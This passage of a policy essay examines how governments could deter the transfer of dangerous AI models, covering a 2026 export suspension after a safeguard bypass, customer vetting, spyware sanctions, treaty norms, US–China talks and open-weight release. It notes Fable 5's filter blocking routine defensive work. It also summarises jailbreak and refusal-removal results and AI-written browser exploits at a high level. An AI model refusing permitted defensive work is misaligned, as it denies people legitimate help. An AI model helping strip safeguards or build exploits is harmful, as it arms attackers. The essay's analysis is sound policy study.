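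The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the workaround was and how Anthropic had responded. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

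Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. If so, the suspension denied attackers very little.

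The legal basis was weak too. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a few countries but applied it to foreigners from every country. The essay also questions whether answering a prompt exports anything, since the user never receives the weights and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that users might distil the model from its answers, but the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

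On 26 June Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt reports of serious bypasses. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after an absence of almost three weeks.

The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the greatest damage was to allies' trust. About 46 countries were already funding their own AI projects, and he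 expects the suspension to make them more eager for independence from American suppliers. If any of these projects succeed, they will add suppliers that American law may not reach.

The suspension showed every developer that Washington could shut down its best product within hours, so r and C were both high. It was much less clear how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic says that it, two governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. To another company, f, the chance of being punished without having transferred anything, would look high. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. The order did not apply to American extremists, but it barred foreign staff at Anthropic whom the company might have needed to fix the fault.

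Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could find and use it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low. A scale like this would help officials decide when to act and give courts a standard for judging reasonable care, though regulators should be wary of thresholds that companies set for themselves.

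### Choosing customers and shifting blame

Developers can also restrict their strongest cyber models to customers they choose. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to Project Glasswing, a defensive programme that had about 200 member organisations by June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies users' identities before relaxing some restrictions.

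Vetting customers gives investigators a shorter list of suspects. If an attack uses a capability that only 200 organisations had, investigators can ask those organisations for their logs. Each customer then has a reason to guard its access keys, and a contract can make the customer pay if its keys leak.

The developer also can no longer argue in its defence, as Twitter did, that it offered everyone the same service, because it picked this customer and its files show what it knew. A prosecutor or a victim will have a much easier case if those files contain a warning that the developer ignored. If its checks were thorough, most of the blame should pass to the customer that lied or lost the key.

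A law that punishes only knowing supply could discourage developers from looking closely at their customers. Governments can avoid this by requiring customer checks for models above some level of capability, and by making failure to check an offence in itself. They would also need to decide how long developers must keep records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses of its safeguards. That may be long enough in the case of a cyberattack, but a biological weapon could take many months to build.

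Restricted programmes also exclude people with good reasons to join. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Glasswing at first admitted only American participants, although banks and power companies elsewhere have the same kinds of software flaws to fix.

### What happened to the spyware vendors

Commercial spyware is the closest test of these threats. Vendors sell software that secretly takes over phones. They generally say they sell only to governments, but some of those governments have used the spyware against journalists and political opponents.

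The best-known vendor is NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology and would normally be refused one. NSO was already deep in debt, and its managers later testified that it lost money in 2023 and 2024.

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. Its lawyers used NSO employees' testimony to argue that customers did little more than enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest, which made it harder for NSO to blame its customers. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and the following May a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it as punishment. In October 2025 the judge cut the total to about $4.4 million. According to trial testimony, NSO had charged European governments about $7 million to hack 15 phones at a time, so the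 reduced award was less than the price of one contract. The judge also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, which was probably a stronger deterrent than the damages, since NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. NSO appealed, and a group of American investors bought control of the company.

Intellexa, which sells spyware called Predator through companies in several countries, has been harder to stop. The United States put parts of the group on the Entity List in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions in 2024 on its founder, Tal Dilian, several associates and related companies. Security researchers saw activity on Predator's servers drop after public exposure and then resume, with signs of new customers. In December 2025 Amnesty International and Google reported that Intellexa was still active. That month, the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the associates.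 An Athens court convicted Dilian and three others in February 2026 over the use of Predator in Greece.

Other vendors closed, moved or found new owners. QuaDream, an Israeli company, reportedly shut down in 2023 soon after researchers exposed it. Israel cut the number of countries eligible to buy its companies' hacking tools from 102 to 37 in 2021, and some Israeli specialists have since set up in Barcelona. An American investment firm bought Paragon, another Israeli vendor, and US immigration authorities later revived a contract with it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, counted 31 American investors in spyware by 2025, up from 11 in its previous count.

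Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to influence how governments buy and regulate commercial hacking tools. More than 20 states have backed its 2025 code of practice on controlling exports of these tools and using them lawfully. The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among the first states to endorse it.

On this evidence, American pressure hurt the companies it targeted but did not end the trade. NSO lost money and changed owners, while Intellexa kept operating through a changing set of companies. Nobody publishes reliable figures for total sales, so it is unclear whether the trade would have grown faster without the sanctions.

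A listing would do most leading AI developers far more damage than it did NSO, because they depend on American chips, investors and corporate customers. But sanctions on a developer could prevent only further transfers, because a group that already has a model's weights can keep using them without its supplier. A spyware customer cut off from its vendor soon loses the ability to hack phones, since phone makers repair old flaws and the vendor must keep finding new ones. Spyware vendors also sold to governments, some of which protected them, whereas few governments would openly protect a company that sold a dangerous model to a criminal gang.

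### Signs that threats are failing

Relocation is the easiest failure of deterrence to notice. Vendors register subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules, senior engineers leave to join them, and the old customers start buying from a new supplier. A government can apply its law to anyone who sells in its market, as the EU does, but that has no effect on a vendor willing to stop selling there.

It is much harder to tell when firms have stopped reporting incidents, because a fall in reports could also mean that security has improved. Regulators could compare the reports with evidence that companies do not control, such as the number of stolen keys for sale on underground forums. If that number rises while companies report fewer thefts, some companies are probably not reporting them. The June suspension may have discouraged openness. Amazon's researchers documented a fault, the government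 learned of it, and one of Amazon's business partners lost its best product for almost three weeks. Lawyers at other companies might therefore prefer not to have such findings put in writing.

Penalties can also affect lawful research. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls, added hacking software to its control lists. When the United States proposed rules to implement the change in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to tell foreign colleagues about software flaws. American officials abandoned the draft, and in 2017 the member states exempted work to disclose flaws and respond to attacks.

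AI safeguards can create the same problem without any export rule. CyberScoop reports that security professionals had complained about Fable 5 blocking routine defensive work. The filter that ended the suspension will probably block more of it. A criminal can switch to another model or buy a stolen key, but a hospital's security team will usually obey the rules. Developers could count how often they refuse requests from verified defenders and report the number to regulators. If refusals rise and attacks do not fall, the restriction is mostly hurting defenders.

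## Setting norms and agreements against transfer

A government can threaten suppliers on its own, but each supplier then has to guess what that government will count as a transfer. A norm is a shared rule about how states should behave, whether or not a treaty makes it binding, and it defines the forbidden act in advance. It also makes punishment easier to justify to allies, because the supplier has broken a rule it accepted rather than one its accuser made up afterwards. An accused state that has kept the rule can say so.

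In the supplier's calculation, easier justification raises r, the chance that someone punishes an identified supplier. Protection for those who comply lowers f, the chance of undeserved punishment. Take the earlier worked example, in which p = 0.6, C = 40, K = 2 and B = 10. Without a norm, r might be 0.4 and f might be 0.1:

(0.6 × 0.4 − 0.1) × 40 + 2 = 7.6

That is too little to deter the transfer. If a norm raised r to 0.5 and lowered f to 0.05, the result would be 12, which is enough. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a norm could make a threat work without better tracing or a harsher punishment.

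Some officials may also obey a norm because they would be ashamed to break it. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant replying to Chan in the Brookings collection, thinks this helped with nuclear weapons. He also credits a consensus among major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable, along with controls on materials and states' duties to regulate companies and individuals.

### What existing agreements cover

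The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. It bars all UN members from giving any form of support to non-state actors trying to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also outlaw such attempts, guard related materials and control exports. Giving an AI model would count as support, so a government that gave one to a cult it knew was trying to make a pathogen would already be breaking the resolution.

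The duty to guard related materials is harder to apply to AI. They include technology only if a relevant international agreement covers it or a state has put it on its own control list. Model weights arguably qualified in the United States while its list included them under entry 4E091, but that entry disappeared in November 2026. The resolution also leaves out hacking and most conventional weapons. It covers missiles only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover the engineers in northern Yemen.

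More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent at least one report to the committee that oversees the resolution. That is a good record, given that some governments objected to the Security Council making laws for every country. But the reports mostly describe laws, and many are years out of date. The committee cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a state, so a country can report a law without enforcing it.

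Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids members to transfer biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". A general-purpose AI model is not a biological weapon, so giving such a model to a terrorist group would more naturally count as assistance. But the article's ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. Members have since agreed that the article covers recipients below the level of the state, which strengthens the case against a supplier, though a government could still dispute the wording.

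The Proliferation Security Initiative is a looser arrangement. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the ship go because there were no legal grounds to seize the cargo. The following year the Bush administration launched the initiative so that willing states could prepare to intercept such shipments within existing law. More than 100 states have endorsed it, though China has not. Members could stop a ship carrying parts for a biological weapon, but model weights can cross a border without any cargo to search. The initiative is useful as a precedent for how to start an agreement, because a few states published short principles and invited others to join.

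The UN's cyber norms are the closest in subject to AI. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under the norms, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools and should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. In 2021 another expert group explained that a state should take reasonable steps once it learns of such activity, but need not monitor everything on its networks. It added that an attack coming from a state's territory does not by itself make the state responsible.

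Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs shows how weak the norm on territory can be. In May 2021 a gang that American officials believed was based in Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. President Biden pressed President Putin to act against such gangs, and in January 2022 Russian police arrested alleged members of one called REvil. A month later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation collapsed. Biden could cite the norm, but Russia obeyed it only while that suited its other aims.

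The table applies the four agreements to some possible transfers. Only Resolution 1540 and the convention are legally binding.

| Transfer | Resolution 1540 | Article III | Security Initiative | Cyber norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state gives a model to a cult that it knows wants a pathogen | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| A state gives a militia a model built for hacking | No | No | No | Yes |
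| A gang steals a general-purpose model from a careless laboratory | Only if a control list covers the model | No | No | Doubtful |
| A state ignores a gang using a stolen model to hack foreign hospitals | No | No | No | Yes, once the state knows |
| A sponsor ships a proxy servers to run drone software | No | No | Only with a link to weapons of mass destruction | No |

The worst biological cases are therefore partly covered already. The largest gaps are carelessness and help with conventional weapons, which are probably more common.

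### The US–China talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials briefly seemed close to a rule specifically for AI transfers. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes him saying it would "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

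Neither government put that promise in its official account. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of improving AI governance and did not mention non-state groups. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. They probably did share that worry, but they had agreed only to hold talks about it.

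The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the leaders agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. This time both governments put the agreement in writing. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes the two statements as similar, except that the White House used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

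The same article quotes an investor who asked whether the text defined an "incident", and whether a stolen model would be one. If the channel covers only runaway AI agents and military accidents, nobody will have to use it when a gang steals a model's weights. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came closest to Bessent's aim. He said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That phrase could cover misuse by terrorists, but a Chinese official could equally apply it to the American military.

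In early November Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

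The main AI announcement from Shenzhen was about military use. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how it would work.

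By the end of November, the two governments had agreed in writing to a dialogue and an incident channel, but not to the protocol on non-state groups that Bessent had announced in May. Phrases such as "misuse and abuse" may still reflect his aim, but they are too vague for any state to be accused of violating them.

### Proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings collection contains more detailed ideas. Chan proposes common safety guidelines that would limit the help that models in both countries give users who want to carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks. He also proposes that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, their patterns of behaviour and their likely aims. Finally, he wants official and unofficial hotlines, partly because a group might attack one country and make the attack appear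 to come from the other.

All three would help deter suppliers, although Chan does not present them that way. Common guidelines would give courts and governments a standard for judging whether a developer was careless. Shared information would raise p, because investigators could connect a group's activity in one country with its accounts in the other. A hotline would lower f if it let an innocent government answer an accusation before anyone retaliated.

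The American and Chinese authors agree about the danger and much else, but less about what has to come first. O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will succeed unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a peaceful settlement. Zheng, by contrast, thinks the United States and China can cooperate against third parties first, despite their rivalry, and that doing so might make their wider relationship more stable.

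Zheng also considers a bilateral deal insufficient, because a group that can't get American or Chinese models can look elsewhere. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines, promote them abroad and use UN bodies to clarify each state's duty to prevent misuse and spread. Qi prefers to begin with small technical exchanges and parallel safety practices. He warns against broad limits on the spread of AI, because poorer countries need it for development, and wants companies and researchers involved as well as governments.

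MacCarthy and Schonander ask for even less than Qi does. They argue that each side should adopt safety measures for its own reasons, without bargaining, and that the official talks should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". They oppose two plans that go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain both countries' AI development. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants red lines on subjects including model theft and use by non-state groups.

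Experience offers some support for their caution. They recount that earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. But exchanging best practices gives neither government a prohibition to enforce. Their favourite precedent suggests a compromise. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his promise conditional on the other's. Two governments could declare the same rule against transfers in this way.

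### Trust, proof and exclusion

Mistrust is the most obvious objection. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation. Trump said of sharing the technology, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Telling a rival about a misused model could reveal what the model can do and how closely its developer monitors users.

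Rivals can nevertheless cooperate against outsiders. Mexican gangs make much of America's fentanyl from Chinese chemicals, so the United States has long pressed China to control the companies that sell them. In September 2026 the United States welcomed Chinese export controls on two more of these chemicals, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and both governments reported recent arrests. This is a fairly close precedent for restraining suppliers that do not intend the final harm. But late controls still help against fentanyl because gangs need new chemicals for every batch, whereas a group that already has a copy of a model doesn't need a supplier to send another.

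Verification is a harder problem. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the military cause until 1992. The convention's members later negotiated over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. As O'Hanlon noted, computers are also hard to monitor.

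If violations come to light in other ways, a rule without inspections can still restrain signatories who fear exposure. But governments should expect it to have little effect on signatories who are confident they can keep a violation secret, and they should not relax their own defences just because others have signed.

Vague thresholds would cause disputes even between honest governments. One country might read a rule against sharing "dangerous models" as covering a chatbot, while another might read it as covering almost nothing. Tests of hacking and biological ability would set a clearer threshold, but the two countries would have to agree on the tests and update them. A simpler sign of danger is a developer's refusal to give the public an unrestricted version of a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But developers could avoid being covered by releasing models without restrictions, so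 the rule needs a test as well.

Developing countries have reason to fear that a rule against transfer will become an excuse to keep AI from them. Nuclear rules let a few states keep their weapons and barred the rest from having them, and export controls have often blocked civilian goods along with military ones. China has made itself a champion of these countries. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports China's view that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A workable rule would therefore have to be narrow enough for Washington to accept and fair enough that the UN's poorer members would accept it too.

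### A minimal norm

The following draft tries to meet those objections. It could begin as matching American and Chinese declarations, which other states could then join.

1. No knowing transfer: a state will not give a covered model, or access to one, to an armed, terrorist or criminal group. It will stop anyone on its territory whom it knows to be doing so.
2. Reasonable custody: a state will require everyone who holds a covered model on its territory, including its own agencies, to guard the weights to a published standard and check who uses the model.
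3. Prompt notice of loss: a state that learns of the theft or leak of a covered model will warn the states in danger within 72 hours. Other states will not punish it for the loss if it does so, unless it had ignored earlier warnings about security.

The draft covers a model if it reaches an agreed score on tests of hacking or biological ability, or if its developer withholds the unrestricted version because of those abilities. Coverage ends once anyone can download an equally capable model. The draft leaves the open release of models, which many Chinese companies practise, to separate rules. It also allows ordinary sales to foreign governments, companies and universities, so it would not reduce what poorer countries can buy. Those countries might need money and technical help to meet the custody standard.

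Investigators would usually discover a knowing transfer through spying, intercepted messages or a seized computer. If they found a covered model on the computer, they would have a short list of possible suppliers. A guilty state would probably claim that someone had stolen the model. The notice clause makes this excuse harder to use, because other governments would ask why the state had not reported the theft. If the state said it had not known about the theft, they could question how well it had guarded the model.

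A state sponsor might report a false theft before handing over the model. Other states should therefore expect a notice to include evidence, such as access logs, and should become suspicious if the models a country reports stolen keep reaching groups friendly to it. Even a false report would warn the potential victims. The supplier might also be a third government that stole a copy from the developer's country. In that case, a report from the developer's country would be honest but would not identify who supplied the group.

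Careless custody of a model is the hardest breach for other states to detect. A government can send auditors into its own companies, but it is unlikely to admit a rival's inspectors. The foreigners who know most about a laboratory's weak security may be spies who are exploiting it, and they have good reason to keep quiet. States could publish their security standards, audit summaries and any fines they impose. This would be better than reporting only on laws, as states do under Resolution 1540, though a determined government could falsify what it publishes. Many breaches would be discovered only after a leak, through the thief's records or the laboratory's staff.

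A failure to give notice is easier to prove, because investigators need only show that officials knew about the loss and that the deadline had passed. Internal messages, whistleblowers and dated advertisements on criminal forums could help. The nearest precedent is a 1986 convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Instruments abroad could not detect a leaked model in this way, so a state could hide the loss for much longer.

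The draft would also have to define when a state "learns" of a loss. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty, though it involved no stolen weights. OpenAI would easily have met a 72-hour limit that ran from the day its staff found Hugging Face's credentials, but a limit that ran from the first alert, in June, would have expired before the attack began. A fair rule might start the 72 hours when staff have good evidence of a loss, and treat a failure to investigate clear warnings as careless custody.

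Washington and Beijing already have an agreed channel for incident notices. They could make it useful against non-state groups by stating that the theft or leak of a covered model counts as an incident.

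## Deciding what to do about open-weight release

The draft norm leaves open release to separate rules because publishing a model's weights differs from handing them to a particular group. A developer who publishes weights acts in public, usually within the law, and gives the model to a vast number of people, a few of whom are dangerous. Threats can do very little once the weights are out, so a government that wants to influence an open release has to act beforehand.

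### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose a gang uses an altered open-weight model to shut down a hospital, and police recover the gang's copy. A lineage test shows which company trained the original model, and prosecutors then look for an offence they could charge the company with.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass them on. This probably didn't violate American export rules, which generally do not apply to software that anyone can already obtain. Even the short-lived US licence requirement for model weights exempted open models. An American ban on publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge, because some US courts have treated computer code as speech.

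The developer also didn't choose the gang as a recipient, so laws that depend on what a supplier knew about the recipient would probably not apply. A negligence claim would fit better, but the developer could blame the attackers and whoever removed the model's safeguards.

Punishing the developer would not protect the next hospital either. Hugging Face could delete its copy of the model, but copies would remain on other websites and private computers. Police could look for whoever passed the file to the gang, but the lineage test does not show who did. Even if a friendly government sent it, the gang could have downloaded the same model for free.

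Model weights spread much as encryption software did in the 1990s. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting messages, when US law treated strong encryption as a munition. It soon spread abroad, and federal investigators pursued him for about three years before closing the case in 1996 without charges. By then people around the world were using PGP. But one programmer could write PGP, whereas training a leading AI model takes a company with expensive processors and a large staff, so governments have only a few publishers to influence.

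Those publishers are also easy to identify, so p in the supplier's calculation is close to 1. A company that wants customers puts its name on its model. (Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 Flash anonymously, as "Ox Alpha", but then confirmed that the model was its own.) The other terms weaken deterrence. The chance of punishment, r, is near zero while publication is lawful. The developer's own loss, K, is small because most of the harm falls on strangers. Its gain, B, includes users, reputation and influence over what other companies build. A law against releasing certain models would raise r without anyone having to trace an attack, but only for developers the law can reach.

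### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, beat leading American models on some industry benchmarks, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at hacking in an October comparison.

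That comparison comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of about three months, so open models have not been catching up on this measure.

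Open-weight models seem to have caught up somewhat in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts them four to seven months behind the closed models they matched, compared with six to ten months for open models released through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the test doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

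AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April, one of them Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By the end of August, the open model GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily produce a gap of six successes. This test suggests a lag of less than five months, but Epoch's broader hacking index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

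Progress is also uneven between developers. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the same set of Chrome flaws, counting partial progress towards an exploit. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Some analysts distrust the lag estimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects objects that Epoch and CAISI both test models in simple standard set-ups instead of with the coding tools the models were trained to use. Officials planning for the arrival of an open model with a particular ability should therefore allow for several months' error in either direction.

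### How well safeguards survive release

Once the weights are public, a developer can rely only on safeguards built into the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply.

Even unaltered open models refuse very little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that the same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and so benefits from the comparison. But government testers found much the same with other Chinese models. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3 helped British and American testers with offensive hacking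 without refusing.

Altering the weights removes most of the remaining safeguards. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model could still do most of its normal work. Criminals can also download models that others have already altered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face for the usual name for such models finds more than 8,000 of them, though many are presumably small or near-duplicates. Anyone judging whether an open release is safe should still assume that attackers will have a version that refuses nothing.

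### What a six-month delay would buy

Suppose that in January a closed model reaches a level of hacking ability that governments consider dangerous in criminal hands. If open models trail by four to seven months, comparable ones would appear between May and August. If the real lag is almost twice the four-month estimate, the earliest would appear around September.

AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders who can use the closed model. A rule might lengthen it by making developers hold back any open model above the threshold for six months after it is ready. Take three developers that would otherwise publish in May, July and August. If one of them ignores the rule, the gain depends on which one:

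| Who ignores the six-month delay | First comparable open model | Months defenders have | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | November | 10 | 6 |
| The developer ready in August | August | 7 | 3 |
| The developer ready in July | July | 6 | 2 |
| The developer ready in May | May | 4 | 0 |

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows what defenders can do with that time. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The new model was not the only reason, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also mentions big improvements in how its engineers directed the models and filtered their results. Later months would probably yield fewer fixes because the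 engineers would already have fixed the bugs that were easiest to find, but even one more month like that April would be worth having.

Other companies expected to have little time before attackers caught up. Palo Alto Networks found 75 vulnerabilities in its products in a month, more than seven times its usual number. Its technology chief, Lee Klarich, said organisations had three to five months before attackers had similar tools, according to Yellow's *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. GLM-5.3 came out at about the end of that period. By then, members of Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

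Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, while Firefox ships updates weekly. The whole Firefox study cost more than $100,000, including preparation, and similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack, so an amateur could not yet do this to any browser they chose. Even so, software makers should use a delay in releasing a model's weights to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as to find more bugs.

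A delay would help less against biological weapons, because vaccines take much longer to produce than software updates. Even Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed quickly, were first authorised in Western countries about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Six months might be enough for governments to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. But if a model could substantially help someone make a pathogen, the sensible choice would be to withhold it until much stronger protections existed.

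### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published an open letter on 24 July 2026 against early restrictions on open-weight AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. OpenAI signed soon after. The list of signatories passed 70 companies and reached more than 270 organisations by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

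The signatories say that open models let hospitals, universities and small firms use AI cheaply, keep control of their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that they admit developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models also carry risks, because a breach or failure at one of a few providers could affect everyone who relies on it.

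IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) prints the letter's opening comparison with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The comparison works well for cost and competition but less well for safety. Users of open-source software have every reason to install a version that fixes a flaw, whereas an attacker who likes what an AI model can do will keep the old version.

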